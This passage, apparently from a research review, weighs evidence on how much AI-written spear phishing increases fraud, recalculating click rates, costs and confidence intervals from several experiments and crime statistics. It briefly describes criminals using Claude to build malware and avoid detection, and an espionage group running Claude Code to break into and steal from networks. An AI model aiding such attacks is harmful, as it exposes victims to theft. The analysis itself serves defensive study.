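Heiding and colleagues took the $136 payoff from industry estimates. They found no credible figure for the share of clicks that lead to money, so they borrowed the rates at which visitors to legitimate shopping and business sites become customers: 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%. For the ordinary job, they tried an American wage of $34.55 an hour and a Russian one of $5.47. They assumed an expert spends 30 minutes on each email, while using the AI takes one minute of human time.

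In five of the six combinations, a human expert would earn more from an ordinary job. The exception is the Russian wage with the highest payment rate, where the expert makes $6.10 an hour more than the job would pay and the AI user makes $338.60 more. The second gain is about 55 times the first, which seems to be the source of "up to 50 times".

The AI's skill adds nothing to this ratio, because the expert and AI emails had the same click rate of 54%. Before subtracting the wage, the AI user earns about 30 times as much per hour as the expert, because each email takes one minute instead of 30. Subtracting $5.47 from both raises the ratio to 55, because it removes nearly half of the expert's income and very little of the AI user's. If each AI email needed two minutes of attention, the AI user's hourly profit would fall by about half. In the same model, AI emails with human edits earn far less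 than unedited ones, because the edits took several minutes and added almost no clicks.

The calculation also charges 30 minutes for every expert email, but the experts in the experiment sent one email to their whole group. Thirty minutes spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each. At that rate, the expert would make about $270 an hour in the most favourable scenario, not far short of the AI user. Heiding and colleagues reasonably point out that a single email would not suit a larger and more varied audience, but the 54% click rate may not apply to that audience either. The Braunschweig experiment is a better basis for comparing costs, because Czybik and colleagues timed the same human emails whose clicks they counted.

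The click rate matters most when the cost of building the system is included. Heiding and colleagues put this cost at $16,120, for 260 hours of an engineer's time, and calculated how many people a criminal on Russian wages would have to target to recover it. The table shows the same calculation with the 10% click rate from Braunschweig instead of theirs.

| Share of clicks that pay | Value of a click | Targets needed at a 54% click rate | Targets needed at a 10% click rate |
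|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.82 | 54,123 | never breaks even |
| 2.35% | $3.20 | 10,213 | about 91,000 |
| 7.9% | $10.74 | 2,859 | about 17,000 |

Automated tailoring looks much less profitable at the lower click rate. In the first row it never breaks even, because each email still takes a minute of the criminal's time, which is worth more than the email's average return of about 8 cents (10% of recipients click, at 82 cents a click). Full automation would remove that minute, and a criminal who bought or copied a finished tool would avoid most of the development cost. Today's AI coding tools would probably also shorten the 260 hours.

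The second column shows most clearly why cheap tailoring could increase the number of attacks. Human tailoring in the Braunschweig style costs $14 per click and loses money at all three values of a click, while AI tailoring costs 29 cents per click and covers its research and writing costs at all three. These values may well be wrong, though, since nobody has measured what a click is worth to a criminal. Heiding and colleagues also leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and say they have probably overestimated profits as a result.

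### Whether small models hid the AI's skill

Critics of the moderate view object that the Braunschweig AI was weak. Its models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and leading commercial models are much larger. Its smallest model extracted facts from web pages, and everything else depended on those facts. A person who beat these models may not be better than AI in general.

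Czybik and colleagues call their result a lower bound. They chose local models partly to satisfy the university's privacy rules, and ChatGPT produced better profiles than their system in a small trial with volunteers. BIFOLD adds that staff had received security training and knew an exercise was coming, so click rates elsewhere would probably be higher.

But training and advance warning should have reduced clicks on all four kinds of email, so they do little to explain why the AI's emails did worse than the researcher's. The same is true of the five-page limit, which applied to both writers. Only the choice of models and the simple prompts put the AI alone at a disadvantage, and it is hard to know how large that disadvantage was. The ChatGPT trial compared profiles without counting clicks, and the longest profiles had produced the fewest clicks. A better model might still do much more with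 a long profile, especially if Czybik and colleagues are right that their models lost the useful details while writing.

Czybik and colleagues also treat the human-tailored emails as an upper bound on what more advanced models could achieve. This seems too confident, because the researcher had seven minutes per person, and a good model could read 50 pages, draft ten emails and send the best one.

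Supporters of the moderate view can concede all this and still defend their forecast about volume. The small models had already cut the cost of a click from $14 to 29 cents. If a leading model matched the researcher's 24.2% click rate at the four cents per email that Heiding and colleagues paid, that cost would fall to about 17 cents, so closing the whole gap in skill would add little to the saving.

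The same reply does not work for forecasts of persuasive skill, which depend on whether the best current models tailor messages better than an expert does. Better tailoring would matter most for targets who were already worth $14 a click.

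## The case for a small update: better writing may not be what limits fraud

People who favour a small update can accept the results of the phishing experiments and still expect little to change. They think that crude emails already found enough victims, and that spam filters, account protection, the difficulty of moving stolen money and the hours each victim takes are what limit fraud. If they are right, email fraud should not have grown much since November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT gave criminals easy access to fluent writing.

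### Crude lures already work

Some of the best evidence that phishing can work without polished writing comes from attackers who could easily have tailored their messages but didn't. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which Ho and colleagues searched 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organisations for lateral phishing, where an attacker takes over one employee's account and uses it to phish other people. Such an attacker can read the owner's old emails and imitate them. Most sent generic text, but a significant share of the attacks still captured more accounts. *Engineered Persuasion* also cites recent research in which people fell for both crude and polished lures.

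These findings show that generic text was good enough to be worth sending, but not that better text would gain nothing. A message from a colleague's real account is believable whatever it says, so the wording probably matters less there than in an email from a stranger. The attackers in Ho's study also worked before language models were available, and they may have sent generic text because tailoring took time, as a supporter of the moderate update would argue.

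### Why a scammer may prefer an implausible story

Cormac Herley argues in *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* that a more convincing lure can lose a scammer money. These scams offer the recipient a share of a West African fortune. Sending the email costs almost nothing, but every person who replies takes up the scammer's time, and most of them will never pay. Herley calls those who reply but never pay false positives, like healthy patients wrongly flagged by a medical test. A far-fetched story drives most of them away at the start, so the few people who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

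The scammer's profit is roughly:

profit = people who pay × payment − replies × cost of handling a reply

Suppose a scammer writes to a million people, of whom 100 could be talked into paying $2,000, and each reply takes $20 worth of the scammer's time. With invented response rates, the two kinds of story might compare like this:

| Story | Replies from people who will pay | Other replies | Income | Cost of handling replies | Profit |
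|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far-fetched | 60 | 1,000 | $120,000 | $21,200 | $98,800 |
| Plausible | 90 | 20,000 | $180,000 | $401,800 | −$221,800 |

In an experiment that counted responses, the plausible story would look 19 times as effective, but using it would ruin the scammer. Herley also finds that cutting the density of potential victims to a tenth can cut the number found to a thousandth, because the scammer can then profitably pursue only the people who stand out most clearly as likely victims.

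The argument applies best to frauds that require a long correspondence. A fake sign-in page collects passwords automatically, so the criminal running it has much less reason to deter people.

### Limits that come after the click

Filters and account protection support the sceptical view less than they might seem to. At the university where Bethany and colleagues worked, about 5% of phishing attacks got past the filters over 60 days, 934 in all. A filter like this prevents many thefts, but a lure that doubles the clicks on delivered emails will still double the losses from them. The same is true of a sign-in code that stops four out of five intruders.

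If criminals are short of time, a better lure can increase losses by less than it increases clicks. In the earlier example of 10,000 emails about a full mailbox, the criminal got into 12 accounts and three companies lost money. A lure with twice the clicks would get the criminal into 24 accounts. If the criminal could exploit only 15 of them before the owners changed their passwords, the expected number of companies losing money would rise from 3 to 3.75, an increase of 25% instead of 100%.

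Exploiting an account takes work. In one attack on the university, the intruders took over seven accounts, set up inbox rules to hide their activity and tried to divert payments to an overseas account. Sign-in codes add another step. DomainTools reports that in 14% of the social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 data, attackers bombarded people with login requests, hoping someone would approve one. Attackers also have to act quickly, since Oest and colleagues found that the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours.

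Moving the money can be harder still. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri followed emailed instructions, supposedly from a title company, and sent $1.3 million to a fraudster's bank account. The FBI had the account frozen. A month later, after another email fraud, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier alert, the receiving bank questioned the payment and the sending bank recalled it. The emails had deceived both victims, but the criminals had reused an account that was already flagged.

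According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which describes this case, the bureau tried to stop 3,900 transfers in 2025, worth $1.16 billion, and froze 58% of the money. This is a real obstacle to fraud, but it didn't affect most stolen money, since those transfers were worth less than 6% of the year's reported losses.

Criminals' time is not fixed either. A gang with more stolen passwords than it can use can sell some or recruit more people, and better phishing messages would make both more worthwhile. So the shortage of time is a reason to expect fraud to grow more slowly than click rates, but only a weak reason to expect it not to grow at all.

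### Email fraud since ChatGPT

IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, publishes the longest series that looks consistent. The 2022 figures come from the *2024 IC3 Report* and the rest from the following year's report, which gives a count of AI-related complaints only for 2025.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing complaints | 321,136 | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
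| Phishing and spoofing losses | $160m | $19m | $70m | $216m |
| Business email compromise complaints | 21,832 | 21,489 | 21,442 | 24,768 |
| Business email compromise losses | $2.74bn | $2.95bn | $2.77bn | $3.05bn |
| Investment scam losses | $3.3bn | $4.6bn | $6.6bn | $8.6bn |
| All reported losses | $10.3bn | $12.5bn | $16.6bn | $20.9bn |
| AI-related complaints | – | – | – | 22,364 |
| AI-related losses | – | – | – | $893m |

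At first sight, the table fits the sceptical view. Phishing complaints fell by 40% in the three years after ChatGPT appeared. Losses from business email compromise, which depends on a convincing message to someone in an accounts department, rose by 11%, roughly in line with inflation. Total losses doubled, but half of the increase came from investment scams, which usually begin with a text message, social media contact or advertisement and continue in a messaging app.

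Data on company breaches show no surge either. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, mostly from 2025. Of these, 16% began with phishing, the same share as the year before, while the share that began with a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. According to CIO Dive, the previous year's edition found that the amount of AI-generated text in malicious emails had doubled while the rate of successful phishing breaches stayed stable. This is about the best evidence the sceptics have, because it compares criminals' use of AI with their results.

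### Why flat figures do not show zero uplift

These series count only crimes that someone noticed and reported, and the people reporting have changed. British complainants filed 102,692 of the FBI's complaints in 2024 and 4,106 in 2025. Over the same year, phishing and spoofing complaints from people who gave an age under 60 rose from about 10,000 to about 104,000. The phishing totals for 2024 and 2025 are nearly identical, but they therefore seem to cover very different groups of victims. If nearly all the British complaints in 2024 were about phishing, phishing complaints from everyone else would have roughly doubled in 2025 while the total stayed flat.

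Most victims never report. AARP, an American organisation for older people, thinks the FBI's loss figures are probably a fraction of the true toll. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, recorded 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025, about five times as many as the FBI's phishing complaints for the whole year. The FBI and the working group count different things, so the ratio is not a reporting rate, but it shows that the complaints leave out a lot of phishing. Under-reporting would matter less for the trend if the same share of victims reported every year.

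Breach categories also change. Verizon's figure for breaches that began with stolen passwords fell to 13% in 2026, but Security Point Break (2026) notes that part of the fall came from making pretexting a separate category. Pretexting, Verizon's term for building trust through an invented scenario, often over the phone, accounted for 6% of breaches in the 2026 edition. A criminal who used AI to move from email to phone calls could therefore add to the harm without adding to the phishing figures. Verizon's 16% is also a share of all breaches, so phishing breaches could have multiplied without raising it if other breaches grew as fast.

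Better defences could also hide an effect of AI. If AI lures raised click rates by 25% while improved filters let through 20% fewer emails, the number of clicks would stay the same (1.25 × 0.8 = 1). Criminals would still benefit from AI, since without it clicks would have fallen by a fifth.

The FBI's count of AI-related complaints does not solve the problem, because it depends on victims mentioning AI. Only 803 phishing complaints and 135 complaints of business email compromise mentioned it in 2025, about half a percent of each category. Someone who receives a fluent email cannot tell who or what wrote it, and the FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how much AI may be involved. The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete. The FBI gives every complaint one type, but the AI-related complaints it lists by type add up to about 13,500, which leaves nearly 8,900 unaccounted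 for.

Rising figures are no easier to interpret. IBM reported a 56% increase in AI-driven attacks in 2026, but that number would rise even if the same criminals carried out the same attacks and just started using AI. Bethany and colleagues found that phishing incidents at their university rose by 15% between 2022 and 2023 and suggested that language models might be the cause, but phishing complaints to the FBI fell by 7% over the same period. Investment scam losses grew by 38% in 2023, 44% in 2024 and 32% in 2025, so their growth didn't speed up as chatbots improved, but nobody knows how fast they would have grown without AI.

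The statistics are still some evidence against a very large effect. If AI had made email fraud five times as successful by 2024, at least one of the FBI and Verizon would probably have detected it, despite changes in reporting and better filters. But an improvement of 20% or 30% could easily have gone unnoticed. The figures also provide little evidence about 2026, because Verizon's data end in November 2025 and the FBI's in December. In Hoxhunt's sample of real phishing emails, signs of AI jumped only in December 2025. That sample may not be typical, and Verizon's contributors had noticed AI text much earlier. But if most criminals adopted AI only at the end of 2025, flat figures up to then are weak evidence about how much it helps them.

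### What criminals have been using AI for

AI companies can see some of what the crime statistics miss, because criminals type requests into the companies' products. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Two thirds of the account holders (560) used its Claude models to develop malware, and 84% sought help avoiding detection. Phishing activity fell by 8.6% between the first and second halves of the year. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher grew from 33% to 56%, though better detection may explain some of that growth.

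The sample used by Guru and colleagues gives a sceptic only weak support for concluding that serious attackers want code from AI more than prose. They chose accounts with enough technical detail to classify, and 80% of those accounts had used Claude Code, a tool for programmers. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks like any other office worker and would be unlikely to end up in such a sample.

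Verizon similarly judged that attackers mostly use AI to automate familiar techniques. Less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted malware it examined relied on techniques that were rare in existing malware. Verizon drew partly on Anthropic's data, so the two reports are not independent. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI's main impact is "currently operational" and its warning that this finding might be out of date by publication.

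Attackers still use AI for phishing. Mimecast, an email security company, cites the same Verizon report as finding that phishing made up 44% of AI-assisted methods of breaking in, more than any other method. Mimecast argues that the lack of a measurable rise in successful phishing is a "lag indicator", meaning that the damage will show up later. That may prove correct, but Mimecast has reason to say so because it sells protection from phishing, and the same argument could be made about any flat series.

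### Whether AI removes the other limits too

The most serious reply to the sceptics is that even if writing was never the bottleneck, AI can do much more than write a first email. For example, it can help scammers talk to their victims. Americans reported losing $7.2 billion to cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025. Scammers spend a long time winning each victim's trust, and according to the FBI, criminal enterprises in Southeast Asia largely run these scams with the forced labour of trafficking victims. The sceptics are right that conversation takes a lot of labour, but chatbots are good at it, and the FBI says investment scammers often use AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly.

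Cheap conversation would also reverse Herley's conclusion. In the example above, the plausible story lost $221,800 because each of its 20,090 replies cost $20 to handle. If a chatbot handled replies for 50 cents each, the plausible story would make about $170,000 and the far-fetched one about $119,000. The plausible story earns more when a reply costs less than about $3.15. So cheaper conversation makes better writing more valuable, and an improvement in lures that was useless to a scammer in 2022 could help one with a capable chatbot.

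Language is another limit that AI loosens. Bethany and colleagues cite a Google Cloud report that models can translate and polish text, removing the mistakes that used to give foreign scammers away. A gang that could once defraud only English speakers can now write to people in Japan or Finland and understand their answers. This increases the number of potential victims even if the lures are no more persuasive than a native speaker's.

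AI can also take over some of the work inside a hijacked network. Guru and colleagues describe an espionage group that set up Claude Code to search for targets, break in, move between systems and steal data without a person directing each step. The group compromised government and infrastructure targets in several countries. This case was exceptional, since only 54 of the 832 accounts had used AI to move through a victim's network at all.

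Getting the money out may remain the firmest limit, because it depends on banks and on people who lend their accounts, whether willingly or because they were deceived. But criminals are adapting to this limit too. The share of money that the FBI froze fell from 66% in 2024 to 58% in 2025, and some account takeovers now involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. The FBI does not attribute this to AI, though software makes it easy to split a theft into dozens of payments.

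This reply gives good reasons to expect more fraud, but little of its evidence comes from the phishing experiments. Heiding's group, Hoxhunt, and Czybik and colleagues counted clicks. They did not test whether an AI could keep a victim talking for six weeks or find somewhere to send the money. A forecaster could therefore expect AI to increase fraud a great deal while basing little of that forecast on these click rates.

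## Who was sampled and what the AI was compared with

Two results matter most to the disagreement between the large and moderate updates: the tie between AI and expert writers in the 2024 Harvard experiment, and the Braunschweig finding that AI tailoring almost triples clicks. Both depend heavily on who received the emails and what the AI's emails were compared with, and readers can check how much from the published counts.

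### A tie among 50 people

Heiding and colleagues recruited 101 people through flyers on and around university campuses and through university mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or donation. Their percentages imply that 14 of 26 people clicked on the AI's emails and 13 of 24 on the expert's. These rates are almost identical, but with so few people the true rates could differ substantially.

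A 95% confidence interval shows how far. It is a range calculated so that, if researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true value. For two click rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the usual approximation for the difference is:

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

With the Harvard counts, this gives roughly 0 ± 28 percentage points. As a click ratio, the interval is 0.60 to 1.7, so the AI could have been much worse or much better than the expert. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would take about 760 people per group, 30 times as many as the experiment had.

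Heiding and colleagues chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a large effect. That was enough to compare AI with the control email, which only 3 of 26 people clicked. The click rate for AI was 42 percentage points higher, with an interval of about 20 to 65. The experiment is therefore good evidence that AI can write a far more effective email than a spammer, but weak evidence that it can match an expert.

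The expert was also at a disadvantage. Heiding and colleagues distinguish "semi-personalized" emails, which use a person's field or workplace, from "hyper-personalized" ones, which use their projects, interests and colleagues. The AI's emails were hyper-personalized, while the expert's single email had to suit a whole group and invited students "from diverse academic backgrounds" to apply. The comparison is fair for judging what AI offers a criminal who would otherwise send everyone the same email, but it overstates the AI's writing skill relative to the expert's.

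The affiliation and field that recruits gave at sign-up also helped the AI find the right person, even when the name was common. A criminal with only a list of names would probably profile the wrong person in more than the 4% of cases seen in the experiment.

Leaving out the 41 recruits who neither clicked nor claimed their reward would give an overall click rate of 73% (44 of 60). That is surely too high, because this would keep everyone who clicked but drop anyone who read the email, distrusted it and forgot about the $5.

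Recruits who never read their email also shrink the measured gap in click rates between the writers. If 40% of each group never opened the message, a 10-point gap among readers would be 6 points among all recruits. The ratio of the click rates would stay the same, but it would be harder to distinguish from 1.

### Recalculating the Braunschweig result

Czybik and colleagues say that AI-based spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing, whether a person or an AI wrote the generic email. Their exact figure is 2.74, which matches the click rate for all tailored emails (10.8%, or 354 of 3,276 delivered) divided by the rate for all generic ones (3.9%, or 144 of 3,653). The 3,276 tailored emails include 99 that a researcher wrote by hand, and without those the ratio is 2.6.

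A larger problem is that 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people without public information, who could not receive tailored ones. They clicked on 3.6% of the generic emails, compared with 5.9% for people with public information. About 17% of the generic emails sent to them never arrived, compared with 9% for the other group, so their addresses probably included more abandoned accounts, and some of them may not have been reading their email at all.

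The experiment allows a fairer comparison because Czybik and colleagues randomly chose 600 people with public information to receive generic emails instead of tailored ones. The table below covers only people with public information and uses the number of emails delivered as the denominator. The researchers published the counts but not these ratios.

| Lure | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate | Click ratio of AI-tailored emails to this lure (95% interval) |
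|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% | – |
| Generic, by AI | 264 | 18 | 6.8% | 1.5 (0.96 to 2.4) |
| Generic, by a human | 283 | 14 | 4.9% | 2.1 (1.2 to 3.5) |
| Tailored by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.62) |

With c₁ and c₂ as the numbers of clicks, the ends of each interval come from multiplying and dividing the ratio by:

e^(1.96 × √(1/c₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/c₂ − 1/n₂))

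AI tailoring therefore multiplied clicks by about 1.5 or 2.1, depending on which generic email it is compared with, rather than by the headline 2.74. Compared with the two generic emails combined, the ratio is 1.8, with an interval of 1.2 to 2.5, so tailoring very probably helped. On the same comparison, the ratio was 2.3 for people with the shortest profiles and only 1.2 for those with the longest.

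The comparison with the generic AI email is too uncertain to show a benefit by itself, since its interval includes 1. The result also depends on whether rates are calculated per email delivered or per email sent. Per email sent, the ratio rises to 1.7, with an interval of 1.05 to 2.6 that just excludes 1. It rises because 96% of the tailored emails arrived but only 88% of the generic AI emails did. These people were randomly assigned to the two types of email, so something about the sending must have differed, but the counts don't show what.

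The lower ratio slightly weakens the case for a moderate update, which relies on tailoring being cheap. Among comparable people, a hundred tailored emails got about 4.5 more clicks than a hundred generic ones, rather than six. At 3 cents per email, each extra click cost about 66 cents instead of 50. That is still very cheap, so the argument about cost holds.

### One researcher against the AI

The table's last row is the best available comparison between an AI and an expert who both tailor their emails. Recipients were randomly assigned to each kind of email, and both writers worked from the same information. The ratio of 0.43 is slightly higher than the 0.41 calculated from the published percentages, which use different bases. Its whole interval lies well below 1. The AI would have tied if about 10 of the 99 people had clicked on the researcher's emails, but 24 did.

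The interval accounts for chance differences in who received the emails, but not for differences between writers. If another expert had got clicks from 15% of recipients, the ratio would have been 0.69, and at 35% it would have been 0.30. Results from a single writer can't show which click rate is more typical of experts.

The researcher was probably better than most criminals. An academic also knows what kind of invitation other academics answer, which a fraudster who has never worked at a university may not. The AI would probably have done better than 0.43 against an average criminal. But the seven-minute limit favored the AI, since a spy or a patient fraudster can spend days on one target. The result is therefore most relevant to skilled attackers who have little time for each target.

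### Some stories get far more clicks than others

There were only two generic emails in Braunschweig, a survey invitation and a password warning. Click rates vary enormously from one story to another, so these two emails may not represent generic phishing as a whole. The intervals don't account for this variation, and a larger sample of recipients wouldn't fix that.

The Phish Scale, from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is an attempt to measure this. Raters count the cues that could give an email away, such as spelling mistakes or a suspicious link. They also judge "premise alignment", which is how well the story fits the recipient's work. The two ratings together show how hard the email is to detect:

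| | Weak alignment | Medium alignment | Strong alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Medium | Hard | Hard |
| Some cues | Easy to medium | Medium | Hard |
| Many cues | Easy | Medium | Medium |

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, applied the scale at an American financial technology company. Each of 12,511 employees received one email, chosen at random from 19 templates in a training company's library. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy lures, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones.

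The study shows how a comparison between AI and human writers can mislead, although it did not make one itself. If an experimenter had given an AI one of the hard stories and a person one of the easy ones, the click ratio would have been about 2.1 even if the two were equally skilled. That is as large as the advantage of AI-tailored emails over the human-written generic email in Braunschweig.

The study is better evidence that stories matter than that the Phish Scale can predict which ones will work. The ratings that Rozema and Davis list do not fit the scale well. A fake warning about software vulnerabilities is rated hard even though it had 18 cues, the most of any email, and a premise that raters thought unlikely. A fake notice of an undelivered email is rated easy even though it had fewer cues, 16, and a very believable premise.

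Other experiments found even larger gaps. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, describes an eight-month experiment in 2023 with more than 19,500 employees of a San Diego hospital system. The weakest of its ten lures, a message about an Outlook password, fooled 1.8% of recipients, and the strongest, about vacation policy, fooled 30.8%, or 17 times as many, according to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a study that reviews earlier experiments, describes one with 7,225 undergraduates in which a threat to their course registration got clicks from 37.3%, compared with an average of 13.3% across eight versions of the email.

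The human-written generic email in Braunschweig was a password warning too, so it may have been a weak comparison. The university had used similar stories in two exercises in 2024, when 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked. The AI's 10.4% is 2.0 times the first rate and 1.5 times the second. These ratios are rough because the earlier exercises took place in a different year and included people without public information. Czybik and colleagues suggest that staff may have become more alert since then, or that more of them may have been on holiday.

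Experiments can solve this problem by testing more stories, but not by adding recipients. Suppose an AI and a person are equally good at phishing, and each email they write is equally likely to use a story that gets 7% of recipients to click or one that gets 15%. If each writes one email, one writer will get more than twice as many clicks as the other in half of all experiments, however many people take part. If each writes ten, the click ratio will usually be between about 0.7 and 1.4.

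IBM's 2023 test compared one AI email with one human email, so its result is less certain than you might expect from its 1,600 recipients. The 2023 Harvard experiment had the same weakness, and the 2024 one had it on the expert's side. Hoxhunt's first test was better, with four emails per side. The Braunschweig comparison of tailored emails depends least on how good any single email happened to be, because nearly every recipient got a different text.

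Choosing a good story is part of the skill of phishing, so an AI that reliably chose better ones should get credit for that. Showing this would take many stories. Experimenters who want to isolate the writing could instead give both sides the same story, or at least stories with the same Phish Scale rating. Rozema and Davis doubt that the scale will remain useful for AI phishing, since AI emails often lack the mistakes it counts. Its rating of how well a story fits the recipient's work should still apply, because tailoring mainly aims to improve that fit.

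### Whether university results apply elsewhere

Both experiments with individually tailored AI emails took place at universities, which are unusually good places for such an attack. Universities publish their staff's names, roles and projects. Strangers also often invite academics to conferences and collaborations, so a fraudulent invitation doesn't stand out. The results probably overstate how well the method would work on, say, nurses or warehouse managers.

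Even at a university, the system found nothing about almost half of the staff. Based on the experiment's click rates, about 7.1% of all staff would have clicked if an attacker had sent tailored emails to everyone it could and generic ones to the rest, compared with 4.8% if everyone had received generic emails. Tailoring would therefore have multiplied clicks across the whole organisation by about 1.5, and the effect would be smaller where fewer employees have public profiles.

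Czybik and colleagues did not collect data from sites such as LinkedIn and Facebook, where many people outside universities reveal more about themselves than on an employer's website. An attacker could search those sites too, so the study understates the danger to people who are active on social media.

Some evidence suggests that personalisation works outside universities too. Hillman, Harel and Toch (2023) sent three simulated phishing emails to staff at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. The staff were more likely to engage with emails that used personalised phrasing. The study did not test an AI that researches each person, so it cannot confirm how large the effect of that kind of personalisation is.

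BIFOLD predicts higher click rates where staff have had no security training, but training seems to make little difference. At the financial technology company, 10.5% of trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the 462 who had no training before the test. In the hospital experiment, training shown after a click on a simulated email reduced later failures by only about 2 percentage points on average. A lack of training is therefore a weak reason to expect much higher click rates elsewhere. Hoxhunt's users may be an exception, because they practise far more often than most employees.

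Differences between people may matter less than differences between phishing lures. Ho and colleagues found that more than 56% of hospital staff clicked on at least one simulated phishing email during the study, although only about 10% clicked on a typical one. If everyone received one email a month and had a 10% chance of clicking on each, about 57% would click at least once in eight months. So the clicks do not seem to have come from a small group of gullible people, and sampling only university staff may be less misleading than testing only one or two lures.

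### What old models can and cannot show

The AI models in these experiments are several generations behind those of December 2026. The Harvard experiment used models from 2024, and the small open models in the Braunschweig system (versions of Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4) were weaker than the best commercial models even when new. The results therefore most likely understate what AI can do now, especially compared with human experts, who have not improved as much.

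It is hard to say how much they understate it. To match the Braunschweig researcher, a newer model would need about 2.3 times as many clicks as the old system got. Because the original comparison was uncertain, the true ratio could be as low as 1.6 or as high as 3.4.

In their test with invented recipients, Heiding and colleagues also asked GPT-4o how suspicious each email looked, and it flagged 50% of those by GPT-3.5, 14% of its own and 2% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But an AI's ratings may predict people's behavior poorly. GPT-4o also flagged five of nine emails by human experts and only 15% of the AI emails that the researchers sent to real people, yet people clicked on both kinds at the same rate. Claude, given the same emails, flagged every AI email, whichever model had written it.

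Better models may not improve every part of the attack equally. When Czybik and colleagues tested models for extracting facts from web pages, the mid-sized one they chose did much better than smaller ones, and larger ones did only slightly better than it. This suggests that the mid-sized model was already close to good enough at this part of the work. But all of the models were small by current standards, so a much more capable one might still do much better.

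Model age should matter less to the comparison between tailored and generic emails. A criminal can use a better model to write either kind, so clicks could rise for both while the ratio between them stays at 1.5 or 2. The ratio could rise if newer models make better use of long profiles, which the Braunschweig system had little success with.

In the Harvard experiment, a 2024 model tied with experts. A 2026 model may well beat them, but the tie does not establish that. If the 2024 model's true click ratio was 0.60, the bottom of the interval, a newer model would need to get two thirds more clicks than the 2024 model to match the experts.

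## Surveys, announced exercises and real inboxes

Experiments on AI phishing differ in how closely they resemble crimes against real victims. Surveys, in which people say what they would do with a message, resemble them least. Field experiments with recruits who have agreed to receive some kind of email are closer, followed by exercises that an employer has announced. Tests on staff who have had no warning come closest.

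An artificial setting can bias the level of clicking, the click ratio or both. Suppose a setting keeps a share *s* of the clicks that a lure would get in a real attack, where *s* is above 1 if the setting encourages clicking. Then:

measured click ratio = real click ratio × (*s* for the AI lure ÷ *s* for the comparator)

A warning lowers click rates, but like Hoxhunt's training, it distorts the ratio between the two lures only if it deters people from one more than the other.

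### Judging messages without receiving them

*Assessing AI vs Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pilot study at Brigham Young University. Twenty-five volunteers each gave details of their job, hobbies and a recent online post. GPT-4 and cybersecurity undergraduates used these details to write text messages. Each volunteer got 12 of the messages on paper, six from each source, ranked them from most to least convincing and marked the point beyond which they would not click.

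The volunteers said they would click on 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students', a ratio of 1.31. The odds of a click (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were 1.43 times as high for GPT-4, but the 95% interval of 0.85 to 2.45 includes 1, so the difference is not statistically significant. Detecting a gap of this size would take about 100 people, according to Paubox's *Study finds some staff cannot spot AI written phishing messages*.

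Francia and colleagues still put an 80% probability on GPT-4 being the better writer, using a statistical model that started from even odds. But the messages differed in more than their wording. 71% of the students had typed a placeholder such as "[URL]" instead of a web address, while GPT-4 left only one placeholder. The researchers replaced the students' placeholders with shortened links, and ten of the 25 volunteers expressed concern about shortened links.

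The substituted links could explain the whole gap. If volunteers clicked on 18.6% of the students' messages with substituted links and 28% of their other messages, the same rate as for GPT-4's, the students' average would be 21.3% (0.29 × 28% + 0.71 × 18.6% ≈ 21.3%). The substituted links would then have put off about a third of the people who would otherwise have clicked. GPT-4 used some shortened links too, so its messages were also at some disadvantage. Francia and colleagues trust their method more for comparing messages than for estimating how many people would click. That is reasonable in general, but here the problem with the links affects the comparison. Even a clear win for GPT-4 would have shown only that it could write more effective phishing messages than novices.

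The same group's larger survey, *Engineered Persuasion*, measures how much personal detail helps an AI. It has no human-written messages, so it cannot provide a ratio of AI to human clicks. The researchers recruited 180 American workers, who typed in facts about their jobs. GPT-4o then wrote eight emails for each worker, using four levels of personal detail across the set. The workers knew the emails were simulated phishing, and they gave 1,436 ratings.

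| Facts available to the AI | Average rating for convincingness (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

The odds of intending to click rose by an estimated 28% with each level. The number of intended clicks rose by less, because odds grow faster than percentages and the estimate compares emails sent to the same person. The most detailed emails got 1.35 times as many intended clicks as the least detailed, or about 10% more intended clicks per level. Only the most detailed emails had clearly higher odds of an intended click than the least detailed.

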